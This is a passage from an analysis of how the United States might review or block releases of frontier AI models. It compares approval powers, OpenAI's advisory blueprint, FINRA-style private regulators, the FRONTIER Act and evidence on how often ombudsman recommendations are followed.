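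A written power could be much narrower than the one officials used in June, when they had no published standard to meet. *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026) reports that five Democratic senators later asked the administration to explain how it judges a model's risk. Rasser's agency would have to explain its decision in writing and meet deadlines. Under the strictest version of Anthropic's framework, officials would also have to identify one of the four violations and persuade a judge.

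This argument is weaker if the existing veto is unlawful. The Civitas Institute argues that the president currently has no legal basis for vetting models before release. Rasser notes that Legion LegalTech's lawsuit against the June order relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before the executive claims a power of great economic or political importance. If a court would have struck the order down, a new statute would give the government a lawful power it now lacks. But Anthropic and OpenAI both complied with the government instead of suing.

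A new law might also leave the old power in place. Neither Rasser nor Sexton proposes to stop officials from using export controls against a model. Judges might be less willing to read an export law broadly once Congress had written a law specifically for AI, but officials who found the new procedure too slow could still try to use export controls. Congress would have to prohibit this use to be sure that a lawful power replaced the informal one.

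### Bills in Congress

In September 2026, a group of senators was negotiating a bill that would let the government block models it considered unsafe. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that companies could challenge a block in federal court. Companies would also have a "duty of care", a legal obligation to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the senators were debating whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. They had not settled how much power the government would have.

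The talks involved Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that they had reached a standstill by the end of the month. Cruz said a committee could not take up the bill until after the November election. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released her own framework, centred on federal testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

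By 4 December, attention had moved to other bills. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious proposals for frontier AI, and the Senate negotiators' draft was not among them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
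- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations and would not set binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. Its emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider that a very long wait given the pace of AI development.

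### Use against disfavoured companies

The main objection to a power to block releases is that a president could use it to punish companies for political reasons. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues that lawmakers should assume their allies will not always be in power when they design AI rules. It cites the Pentagon's attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to remove limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Sexton, who supports mandatory vetting, concedes that the current administration or a later one could use control over releases for reasons other than safety.

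Rasser replies that the existing system is already open to this kind of abuse, since one company's private report set off the June shutdown. The proposed agency's leaders would serve fixed, staggered terms. The agency would have conflict-of-interest rules and get its money from Congress instead of industry fees. The Government Accountability Office would review its work, and the agency would close unless Congress renewed it.

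These protections would help, but they depend on an independent agency. The three bills that Hashim and colleagues describe put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary signed the June order. Even an independent agency can lose its ability to act if its seats stay vacant, as happened to the nuclear safety board.

Requiring officials to go to court is a stronger protection, because they must persuade someone outside the administration. But a temporary order could do a lot of damage before a judge rules. Fable was offline for 18 days, and a company facing a similar loss might give in even if it expected to win. Anthropic's limits on the agency's discretion also leave some room for bias, because the agency would still decide whether an evaluator was qualified and had enough access. Hostile officials could be stricter with a company they disliked.

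Court review of blocks would do little about favouritism, because a judge would have no block to examine if officials ignored a dangerous model from a friendly company. Asterisk cites a whistleblower bill that would let workers go to federal court if the Labor Department has not ruled on their complaint within 180 days. Congress could similarly let someone outside the administration, such as a state attorney general, ask a court to act when the regulator does not.

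State laws can also provide a check on a federal regulator that does too little. The Senate negotiators wanted to stop states from enforcing some of their own rules on catastrophic risks, while the three newer bills would leave stronger state laws in place. In September, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged senators to set binding federal standards and let states go further. Anthropic would accept limits on state power only if Congress passed a law at least as strong as its own framework.

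## The case for review without a power to block

OpenAI also wants Congress to make testing compulsory but let developers decide whether to release their models. In June 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress to pay for more testing at the Commerce Department and to reject any requirement for government approval before release. Rozen (2026), in *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals*, noted that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that federal requirements could hurt the industry's profits if they slowed releases. In 2023, however, Altman had suggested to Congress that an agency should license large AI systems (GZERO Media's *Altman to Congress regulate me please*).

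### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its blueprint for a federal framework, would make CAISI permanent. Once CAISI had enough expertise and staff, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI would assess what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains. It could recommend changes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments".

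Congress would set a deadline for these evaluations, though OpenAI does not suggest what it should be. If CAISI missed the deadline, for example because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

OpenAI relies on several other measures to make CAISI's advice matter:

- The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded.
- Independent auditors would check every year whether large developers had met the safety requirements and followed their own safety plans.
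- Federal agencies could not use frontier systems that had not gone through a recognised safety evaluation, or buy products that rely on such models for sensitive work.
- Developers would remain liable for severe harm, without a blanket exemption from responsibility.

Suppose CAISI finds that a model's safeguards against helping bioweapon makers are easy to bypass, and the developer launches it anyway. Customers can read the warning. If someone then uses the model to cause harm, the developer will struggle to convince a court that it did not know about the fault. The purchasing rule adds less pressure in this case because, as written, it excludes only models that have not been evaluated, so bad results don't disqualify a model.

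Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said in June that it was too early to discuss government approval. "I think you have to do these first steps", he told Politico in *OpenAI diverges from White House on AI* (2026), before working out "the additional pieces". By September he had gone further, calling in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) for shared standards on when AI development should slow or stop, but he did not propose an agency that could halt a release. OpenAI also backed the parts of the FRONTIER Act that would require independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

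### Opposition to licensing

White House officials who rejected an approval agency were mostly worried about delay. In May Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying a process "just like an FDA drug". Other officials quickly played this down, and Hassett then said nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs" (Axios's *AI executive action stalled by infighting*, 2026). In July the outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said "There will not be an FDA for AI" (PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026).

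David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, put the US lead over China at six to nine months and argued that "every month counts" (Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). In August he said that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", where models would wait in long queues for approval, as at the offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that restaurants and carmakers still compete under safety rules, and that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. These examples show that regulated industries can thrive, but not whether a queue could erase a US lead of a few months.

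Sacks accepted some forms of review. In a post quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), he welcomed the 30-day period in Trump's June order because developers could take part "without delaying new model releases".

The administration was less consistent in practice. Weeks after it forced Anthropic's models offline, a White House official said of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that "no such permission is required or granted" (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). Later in July, PYMNTS's *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models* (2026) reported that the White House was exploring a safety regulator after complaints about the administration's restrictions.

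Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes licensing for other reasons. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño 2026) argues that a licensing agency would probably come to serve the companies it regulates, punish those the government dislikes and leave developers unsure of the rules. Londoño sees a greater risk of retaliation with AI because people use it to produce speech. But Londoño considers the current informal system even worse than formal licensing, under which officials would have to give public reasons and allow appeals. The essay calls on Congress to set clear limits on what officials can do, so it does not support leaving review voluntary and undefined.

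### Testing is too immature to justify refusals

To refuse a release fairly, a reviewer needs a clear definition of the danger, a reliable way to measure it and a threshold above which it is unacceptable. Fatima Faisal Khan, an analyst at the Institute for Security and Technology, reviewed OpenAI's blueprint provision by provision and found that much of this does not yet exist. Researchers have not agreed on how to evaluate a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also have no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI.

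Weak tests are a problem for a body that can block releases, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 20 out of every 1,000 models are too dangerous to release. A test catches 16 of them, but also wrongly flags 196 of the 980 safe models. If the body blocked all 212 flagged models, it would stop about 12 safe ones for each dangerous one. If it could only advise, the developer of a wrongly flagged model would face some extra checks and perhaps some bad publicity.

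Supporters of a power to block can reply that a 7.5% chance of catastrophe is a good reason to wait. In the earlier example, a 0.5% chance of preventing the catastrophe was enough to justify a month's delay. But a delay helps only if someone uses it to find out whether the danger is real and, if so, fix it. Immature testing is therefore a better argument against long or permanent refusals than against short ones.

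When tests are weak, an adviser can report how uncertain its findings are, although its advice becomes easier to dismiss. If a body with approval power approves a model on the same evidence, people may think the government has vouched for it. OpenAI would therefore build up CAISI's expertise first and add responsibilities gradually, with the staff and money to carry them out.

### A weaker reviewer is less worth capturing

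A government that controls access to the market can demand favours from developers in return for letting them launch. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, says this happened in China. The country's algorithm registry and safety reviews began as light requirements that applied after launch, but regulators then started to withhold approval until models conformed to what the government calls "core socialist values".

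An advisory reviewer cannot block a release by withholding approval. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises much of OpenAI's plan, but it accepts that there is value in not having one government censor decide what a company can release.

But China's experience is also a warning about advisory review, because a light system there turned into licensing. The policy analyst Dean Ball thinks a civilian agency that does most of its testing in the open can avoid this. Ball warned, in a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, that the classified testing in Trump's order makes a voluntary system more likely to become compulsory.

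Politicians and companies may still want to influence an adviser whose findings people take seriously. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked staff at CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to report informally to a White House office.

Companies could also gain influence through the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers on ways to measure recursive self-improvement, partly using data the developers supply. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that whoever defines such a benchmark decides what counts as dangerous. It recommends that CAISI publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say over what they contain.

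The best reply is that capturing an advisory body achieves less than capturing one that can block releases. Someone who controls an advisory body can suppress a warning or exaggerate a fault, but cannot use it to keep a competitor's model off the market.

### Starting early and speaking frankly

The government can test a model without a new law if the developer agrees. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, May 2026) argues that the administration could start voluntary tests using CAISI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's existing tools. OpenAI's proposed compulsory evaluations would take longer, because Congress would have to pass a law and CAISI would have to build up its staff.

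Developers may also be more open with a reviewer that cannot stop them, as Aghion and Tirole's model suggests. Reviewers may find it easier to report a serious doubt if doing so does not automatically block a launch.

The release of GPT-5.6 gives this argument some support. Axios reported that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions while CAISI tested the model, and Altman said the company made many changes during its talks with officials (Fortune). But OpenAI may have cooperated partly out of fear of export controls.

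That fear could also make developers less frank. Mowshowitz expects the White House and national security agencies to act on a sufficiently alarming test result whether or not a law specifically allows it. A developer that expects this has reason to be careful about what it tells even an advisory body. The law would have to limit how other officials can use the findings, but a strict limit could prevent them from responding to a real emergency.

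Officials can also stop an adviser from speaking publicly. In May CAISI's staff had to take down a web page about new testing agreements days after publishing it, and nobody told them why, a source told Axios. OpenAI's plan would reduce this problem by making developers publish the findings. But developers could remove sensitive material from their own safety reports, and the Institute for Security and Technology points out that the plan names nobody to settle disputes about what they leave out.

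### Liability and publicity as deterrents

A developer that expects to lose customers or pay damages for ignoring a warning from CAISI may fix a fault before launch, without the government having to decide whether the model is safe enough. The government can also use its own spending as leverage. The Institute for Security and Technology considers the purchasing rule one of the plan's more enforceable parts because it needs no new legal authority, though it needs a recognised evaluation.

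Liability is much less developed in the blueprint. OpenAI does not explain who could sue, how careful a developer would have to be or whether following the rules would help its defence. Courts usually ask whether a company acted carelessly, but the blueprint focuses on how severe the harm was. The institute warns that this could leave people without a remedy for harms that are significant but not severe enough to be covered.

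Liability is weakest against catastrophes, because damages cannot undo them and a company cannot pay more than it has. A hypothetical company worth $500 billion that caused $5 trillion of harm could pay for at most a tenth of it. Mowshowitz thinks even billion-dollar fines would probably not be enough on their own. OpenAI's Lehane (2026) wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that CAISI should help prevent harm "rather than relying primarily on accountability afterward".

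The institute still considers disclosure and liability workable for most of the plan. Their success depends largely on whether companies act on published warnings, which can be judged from the record of other advisory bodies.

### Deadlines and missing definitions

Because CAISI could not withhold permission, the Institute for Security and Technology compares its proposed role to "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". A red team attacks a system to find its faults. The deadline could weaken even that role. If CAISI had enough staff to evaluate three models in a month and developers submitted five, two could reach the public without a completed evaluation, leaving no finished findings for developers to publish or courts to consider. A developer worried about its results could choose to submit its model in a busy month.

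A draft House bill implies funding of about $100 million a year for CAISI, according to the institute. The institute expects the main difficulty to be hiring experts who could earn more at AI companies, rather than getting enough computing power, since testing a model takes much less of it than training one.

OpenAI's supporters can reply that making developers wait would punish them for the government's failures and let a hostile administration block releases by leaving CAISI short of staff. The institute suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission to launch. An extension would give CAISI more time, but it would also briefly block the release, which OpenAI's plan rules out.

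The blueprint also leaves "severe risk" undefined, although its rules on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term. Agreeing on a definition could take years. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and the institute says that four years later it was still not settled which incidents companies must report.

OpenAI says its recommendations are guiding principles and expects lawmakers and experts to work out the details. A vague term may matter less when the reviewer only gives advice, because a disagreement over what the term means cannot keep a model off the market. But judges would need a precise definition to decide whether a company was liable or had unlawfully punished a whistleblower.

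Timing also matters, because OpenAI wants a federal law to override state laws on the same risks. The institute warns that California could lose its current protections if this happened before CAISI was ready. Mowshowitz is also wary of giving up state powers for what might be modest transparency rules. Congress could avoid a gap in protection by leaving state laws in force until CAISI could complete its evaluations on time.

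## The case for limited or growing powers

OpenAI argues that testing is too immature to justify refusing a release. Tests may improve enough for a reviewer to refuse one fairly, so some proposals would let the reviewer's powers grow as its methods improve. Others would divide the powers between private experts, who would inspect developers, and a government official, who would step in only in an emergency. A more modest proposal would give a body only the power to publish the names of companies that have failed to answer its questions.

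### Powers that grow

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, set out a two-phase plan in July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The United States would create a standards body funded mostly by industry, with independent experts on its board. At first, developers would voluntarily share their frontier models with it up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective and robust, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the American market. Hassabis adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

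This order is attractive because the reviewer's early mistakes would do little harm. Suppose its tests wrongly flag a fifth of safe models, as in the earlier invented example. In the voluntary phase, the reviewer could discover this by comparing its warnings with what happened after launch, without having blocked any of them. Developers would also help write the first tests. Later the reviewer would write its own and keep them secret, so that developers could not train their models to pass.

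Google had published a related plan a month earlier. *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, which industry would fund and a federal agency would supervise. The scope of review would expand over time. At first, independent auditors would check each year whether a developer had followed its own published safety plan. Once the FARO had adopted technical standards, it could require audits of the models themselves.

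Google would let developers respond to an auditor's findings before the report was final, and would keep the final reports confidential. Confidentiality protects details that hackers could use, but the public would learn little from the audits during the years when the organisation had the fewest powers. OpenAI's blueprint would at least make developers publish what the government's testers found. Google does not explain whether a developer that failed an audit could still launch its model.

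### How FINRA works

Both plans draw on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbroking firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that makes and enforces binding rules for the industry that pays for it, under a government supervisor. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA.

FINRA writes rules for brokers and submits them to the SEC, which can also add or delete rules. FINRA's staff inspect firms and investigate violations. FINRA can fine or expel a firm, and expulsion may put the firm out of business. The firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry.

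Thomas, who had proposed an AI version in April, gives the most detailed design. Every frontier model, even one meant only for internal use, would have to pass safety evaluations before deployment. A developer could appeal a ruling to the organisation's board, then to a government supervisor built out of CAISI, and finally to a federal court.

The supervisor exists partly because a private regulator has little reason to keep improving its rules. Thomas expects that, without pressure, it would write one set that satisfied the law and then stop. The supervisor could therefore request a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and impose its own if the private regulator's response was inadequate. Developers would usually prefer to draft the rule themselves, so this threat should keep them working on the rules. The supervisor could also punish developers directly if the private regulator would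 not.

Thomas sees two advantages in a private body over an ordinary agency. It could pay engineers about $1 million a year, which Congress does not let agencies do. It could also be more independent, because only its own board could remove its members, whereas the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will.

### Divided powers

Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that a government commission license several competing private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers. Developers could choose whether to join. In return for certification, a developer could not be sued for injuries or losses that its users caused by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

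Competition between oversight bodies could lead developers to choose the most lenient one. Ball would let the commission revoke a negligent body's licence, which would remove the legal protection from every developer it had certified. Careful developers would then have reason to avoid a lax body that also certified careless developers. Ball calls this a blunt instrument, and it might be too blunt to use if one body had certified most of the industry.

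Ball credits much of the idea to *Regulatory Markets* (2023) by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. When the paper came out, Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI and has welcomed a bill based on it.

That bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since revised it. The July version would work as follows:

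1. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must hire a licensed verifier and give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
2. At least every six months, the verifier reports to the developer and the Commerce Department on whether the developer is controlling catastrophic risks well enough. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about any faults.
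3. If the verifier determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.
4. The Secretary may suspend or restrict the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgment. A longer suspension needs a written finding and lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new one.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. The 72-hour deadline starts when the verifier reaches its conclusion, so a verifier could take a long time to decide without missing it. The Secretary can also act without a referral.

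The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank where Ball also held a post in 2025, supports this division of labour. Specialists would do the regular inspections, and the Commerce Department would intervene only when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An official who suspended a model would have to give reasons, state the conditions for lifting the order, and justify it again every few months.

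Unlike Rasser's and Sexton's plans, the FRONTIER Act also tries to stop officials from falling back on export controls. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes the emergency orders as the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But an official could still claim a different reason, such as foreign espionage.

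Developers would have less protection in the first weeks of a suspension. They could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, but the Secretary could choose the hearing officer. Except on constitutional claims, no court could review the order until the Secretary made it final. A suspension as long as Fable's could therefore end before any judge reviewed it.

The bill also departs from Ball's bargain by making verification compulsory for the largest developers and giving the protection from lawsuits to the verifiers instead of the companies they inspect.

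### Powers of exposure

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, published in October, propose a body that would not test models at all. It would ask developers, investors and others who use or regulate frontier AI three questions:

- Who inside the organisation can stop a decision, and who answers for approving it?
- Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
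- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

A proper answer would need a named person, a date, a number that outsiders can measure, and a way to stop that someone has used or tested, or an admission that the company has never used or tested one. The body would publish each answer with its own judgment and the company's response. It could not stop a launch, but it would "make going ahead without an answer visible".

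Asking developers what their safety overseers can do, and how often they have done it, requires no new law and no agreement on how to test for dangerous capabilities. A developer could answer without revealing how its models work or slowing down. Journalists, employees and investors could check an answer like "Our safety director can halt training, and did so twice this year", unlike a general assurance such as "we take safety seriously".

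The body would have five to seven members, none of them from a company or fund it judges. Participating developers and investors would pay into a shared account, with no contributor providing more than 20%. If no developer or fund had taken part after two years, the body would dissolve and say so, to prevent an ignored committee from making the industry look supervised. However, a single participant would be enough to keep it going.

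Rosenbacke and colleagues do not think exposure is enough. They separately want a supervisor inside each frontier developer with the power to stop large training runs and dangerous releases. Contracts would establish this power at first, and law would do so later. They also disclose that three of them work on tools for reviewing decisions and could benefit if companies adopted the idea.

### What it costs to overrule a reviewer

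An economic model of central banks helps explain why an oversight body might work best if others can override it, but not easily. In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), Susanne Lohmann considers a government that wants low inflation but is tempted to raise it slightly for short-term gains. The government therefore hands control to a central bank that cares more about inflation. After a severe economic shock, though, the bank's strictness could do great harm. Lohmann lets the government override the bank at a fixed cost and finds that the best cost is above zero but finite.

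The government overrides only when accepting the bank's decision would cost it more than *c*. Suppose that its stakes in a series of disagreements are spread evenly from 0 to 100:

| Cost of override (*c*) | What the government does | Decisions that stand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Overrides whenever it disagrees, so the body only advises | 0% |
| 70 | Overrides when its stakes are above 70 | 70% |
| 100 | Never overrides, so the body has a final block | 100% |

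In Lohmann's full model, the government never has to override the central bank, because the bank foresees when it would be overridden and gives way just enough to prevent it. A body that reviews AI models and is never overruled may likewise be softening its decisions in the cases that matter most to politicians.

The middle proposals can be read as different settings of *c*. Rosenbacke and colleagues would use embarrassment to raise it slightly above zero. Hassabis would start low and raise it once the tests had proved effective. The FRONTIER Act would make it very high for a developer under an emergency order, but only until the order lapsed.

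The analogy with central banking fails when we consider which decisions get overridden. In Lohmann's model, high stakes are a good reason to overrule the bank, because they mean the economy is in trouble. In AI model review, the stakes for politicians and developers may be highest when a model is unusually capable and promises billions of dollars or a lead over China, but such a model may also be unusually dangerous. With *c* at 70, the 30% of decisions that are overridden could include the ones that most needed to stand.

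A central bank can also correct a bad interest rate later, while the release of a model's weights is permanent. And the cost of override, *c*, is hard to fix in advance when it depends on how much the press and the current administration care. These differences favour a cost that rises with the severity of the possible harm.

### Industry capture

A regulator that depends on companies for money and expertise may go easy on them. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring brokerage firms over investors. A former head of enforcement at FINRA said its fines were so low that some large firms found it cheaper to pay them than to follow the rules. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises lawyers in securities cases, counted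 at least 13 that it thought deserved the label.

Thomas would give independent members a majority of two or three seats on the AI organisation's board, and fund the organisation through a charge on companies that supply computing power. Developers would also want the organisation to scrutinise their rivals. But FINRA already has a public majority, and its critics still consider it too lenient. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) warn in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that public members can develop conflicts of interest over time. They propose using only non-industry money to define what counts as safe, and letting companies pay for shared testing equipment.

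Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would hire their own verifiers. But a verifier would lose its licence if the models it approved proved too risky, unless it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy.

### Constitutional limits on private regulators

Congress generally cannot give a private body coercive power without keeping a public official in charge. In a Cato Institute essay, *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, Frazier (2026) cites a recent case in which FINRA tried to expel the firm Alpine Securities through a fast procedure. In a preliminary ruling, a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably could not do this before the SEC had reviewed the merits. An AI body that kept a model off the market could face the same challenge.

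Closer government supervision would reduce the legal risk, but it could bring back the delays that a private body was supposed to avoid. Frazier argues that this has already happened in finance. The SEC began in 1934 with reserve powers that its chairman compared to a shotgun "behind the door". In 1975 Congress gave it much more control over the private regulators' rules and penalties.

Frazier would instead create several specialised private bodies, each answering to an existing agency, such as one for biological risks under the Department of Health and Human Services. The bodies would write and run tests. Either the agency would decide whether to suspend a model, or it would promptly review a body's decision to suspend one before that decision took effect.

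The FRONTIER Act largely fits this advice because the Commerce Secretary issues the orders. Thomas's organisation and Hassabis's second phase fit it less well, since a private body's test result could keep a model off the market before any official had reviewed it. A short, fixed deadline for that official review would help.

### A second phase that never comes

Hassabis does not say when review would become mandatory, what standard the tests would have to meet, or who would judge whether they had met it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Kahn, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary review but said there must be "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory review.

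Without such a plan, a developer that preferred voluntary review could argue for years that the tests were not ready. Congress would probably also have to pass a law. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

The FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write its licensing rules but sets no deadline for licensing a verifier. The largest developers don't have to hire a verifier until a year after the department licenses the first one with room for clients, so if it never licensed one, the duty would never begin. The bill gives this work to a new Under Secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the bill for doing so little to set up the Under Secretary's office.

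The July version of the bill would have barred states from enforcing their own rules on frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reports. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, so people in states with such laws would keep some protection during the wait.

Congress could make the second phase start automatically on a set date unless a named official found that the tests were not ready and published the reasons. Developers could then no longer hold off the second phase by stalling. But the date might arrive while the tests were still poor, and the reviewer would have to start refusing models on weak evidence. Judging how well such deadlines work in practice would require looking at the record of other regulators.

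### Where the three views part

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that Amodei, Hassabis and Altman agree on the main dangers but differ on whether the government should be the sole final referee. Behind that disagreement are several narrower questions:

- **Can reviewers recognise a dangerous model before release?** If the evidence is weak, supporters of a power to block would still allow a short delay, OpenAI would leave the decision to the developer, and Hassabis would wait for better tests.
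- **Do companies act on advice they dislike?** If publicity and the threat of lawsuits are enough to change a launch, a power to block adds delay for little benefit. If they are not, an advisory body will fail when a developer most wants to go ahead.
- **What happens when the reviewer runs out of time?** The model could launch, as OpenAI proposes, or wait, as under a strict approval system. The FRONTIER Act would let it launch but allow the government to suspend it later.
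- **Who should have the last word?** The candidates are the developer, a private regulator, a government official and a court, and each could abuse the power or fail to use it.
- **Which mistake is easier to correct?** Lawmakers may never strengthen a body that starts weak. A body that starts strong may cause enough delay and resentment for them to cut it back.

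## Are bodies that can only recommend ignored?

Ombudsmen and accident investigators have spent decades making recommendations that nobody has to follow. By the usual counts, governments and companies accept most of them. But those counts include many small requests, and some of the most expensive recommendations have not been adopted.

### From complaint to report

An ombudsman is an official who investigates complaints about public bodies or, in some cases, private companies. Most can obtain files and question staff but can only recommend a remedy. The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, follows a typical procedure:

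1. Someone complains, having first tried to settle the matter with the institution.
2. The Ombudsman's office checks that the complaint is within its remit and decides whether to open an inquiry.
3. If something has gone wrong, the office may propose a solution.
4. If that fails, the Ombudsman can publicly find maladministration, meaning poor conduct such as long delays or unfair treatment, and make a formal recommendation.
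5. If the institution still refuses, the Ombudsman can close the case with a critical finding or ask the European Parliament for support.

The European Ombudsman dealt with 3,490 complaints in 2025, of which 1,241 were within its remit, and opened 480 inquiries based on complaints, according to its *Annual Activity Report of the Authorising Officer by Delegation* (2026). Some cases end as soon as an inquiry begins. In May 2025, one subcontractor was still waiting to be paid for work that had finished the previous October. After the Ombudsman opened an inquiry, the European Commission apologised and paid the outstanding amount with interest.

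Ombudsmen usually judge how an organisation made a decision, not whether the decision was wise. *Women's State Pension age*, a report by the UK's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, explains that the office checks whether officials met the standards of good administration and does not replace their choices with its own. An AI reviewer has a harder task because it must judge whether a model is too dangerous, and a developer can dispute that judgment more easily than a finding of an administrative error such as a lost letter.

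### What the acceptance rates count

EU institutions responded positively to 70 of the 97 proposals that the European Ombudsman made in cases closed in 2024. The acceptance rate was 72%, down from 82% a year earlier, and in cases of public importance it fell from 83% to 67%. The Ombudsman published these figures in the report for 2025 because institutions have up to six months to answer some proposals.

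The overall rate of 72% combines three kinds of proposal. Institutions accepted 89% of proposed solutions and 78% of suggestions for improvement. The Ombudsman gives no figure for formal recommendations but calls the responses "disappointing". The rate for recommendations must have been below 72%, since the other two are above it, so institutions were least cooperative in the disputes that had gone furthest.

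Even support from elected politicians may not be enough to get a recommendation followed. In 2023 the Ombudsman asked the European Parliament to help persuade the Commission to answer requests for documents faster. The European Parliament (2024) passed a resolution the following March expressing great concern about the delays. In 2025 complaints to the Ombudsman about access to documents reached a record high for the fourth year running, and the Ombudsman still described the Commission's delays as a systemic problem.

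Advice can take years to have an effect, so an acceptance rate that counts only replies from the first few months can miss later changes. The European Ombudsman investigated the Commission's dealings with tobacco lobbyists in 2016 and was still following the matter in 2025, when the Commission won praise for adopting new measures.

England's Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman has a much higher rate. Its *What are people complaining about?* reports that councils and other local authorities acted on its formal recommendations in 99.9% of cases in 2025–26. That figure includes late action, and authorities missed the agreed date more than 750 times. The ombudsman's 2024 review found that councils carried out 20.8% of remedies late (*Councils compounding residents' concerns by failing to deliver improvements on time*).

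The European rate measures favourable replies, while the English rate measures how often authorities did what the ombudsman recommended. English councils also have less room to argue. According to a legal note published by Mondaq, they must accept the ombudsman's findings of fact unless they can show a serious flaw or produce new evidence.

The UK's Parliamentary Ombudsman, who investigates central government, has a similar record. In April 2026 an MP told the House of Commons that public bodies comply with 99% of the office's recommendations (Westminster Brief's *State Pension Age Changes*). The MP was complaining about a refusal to comply that affected millions of women.

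### When a minister may reject a finding

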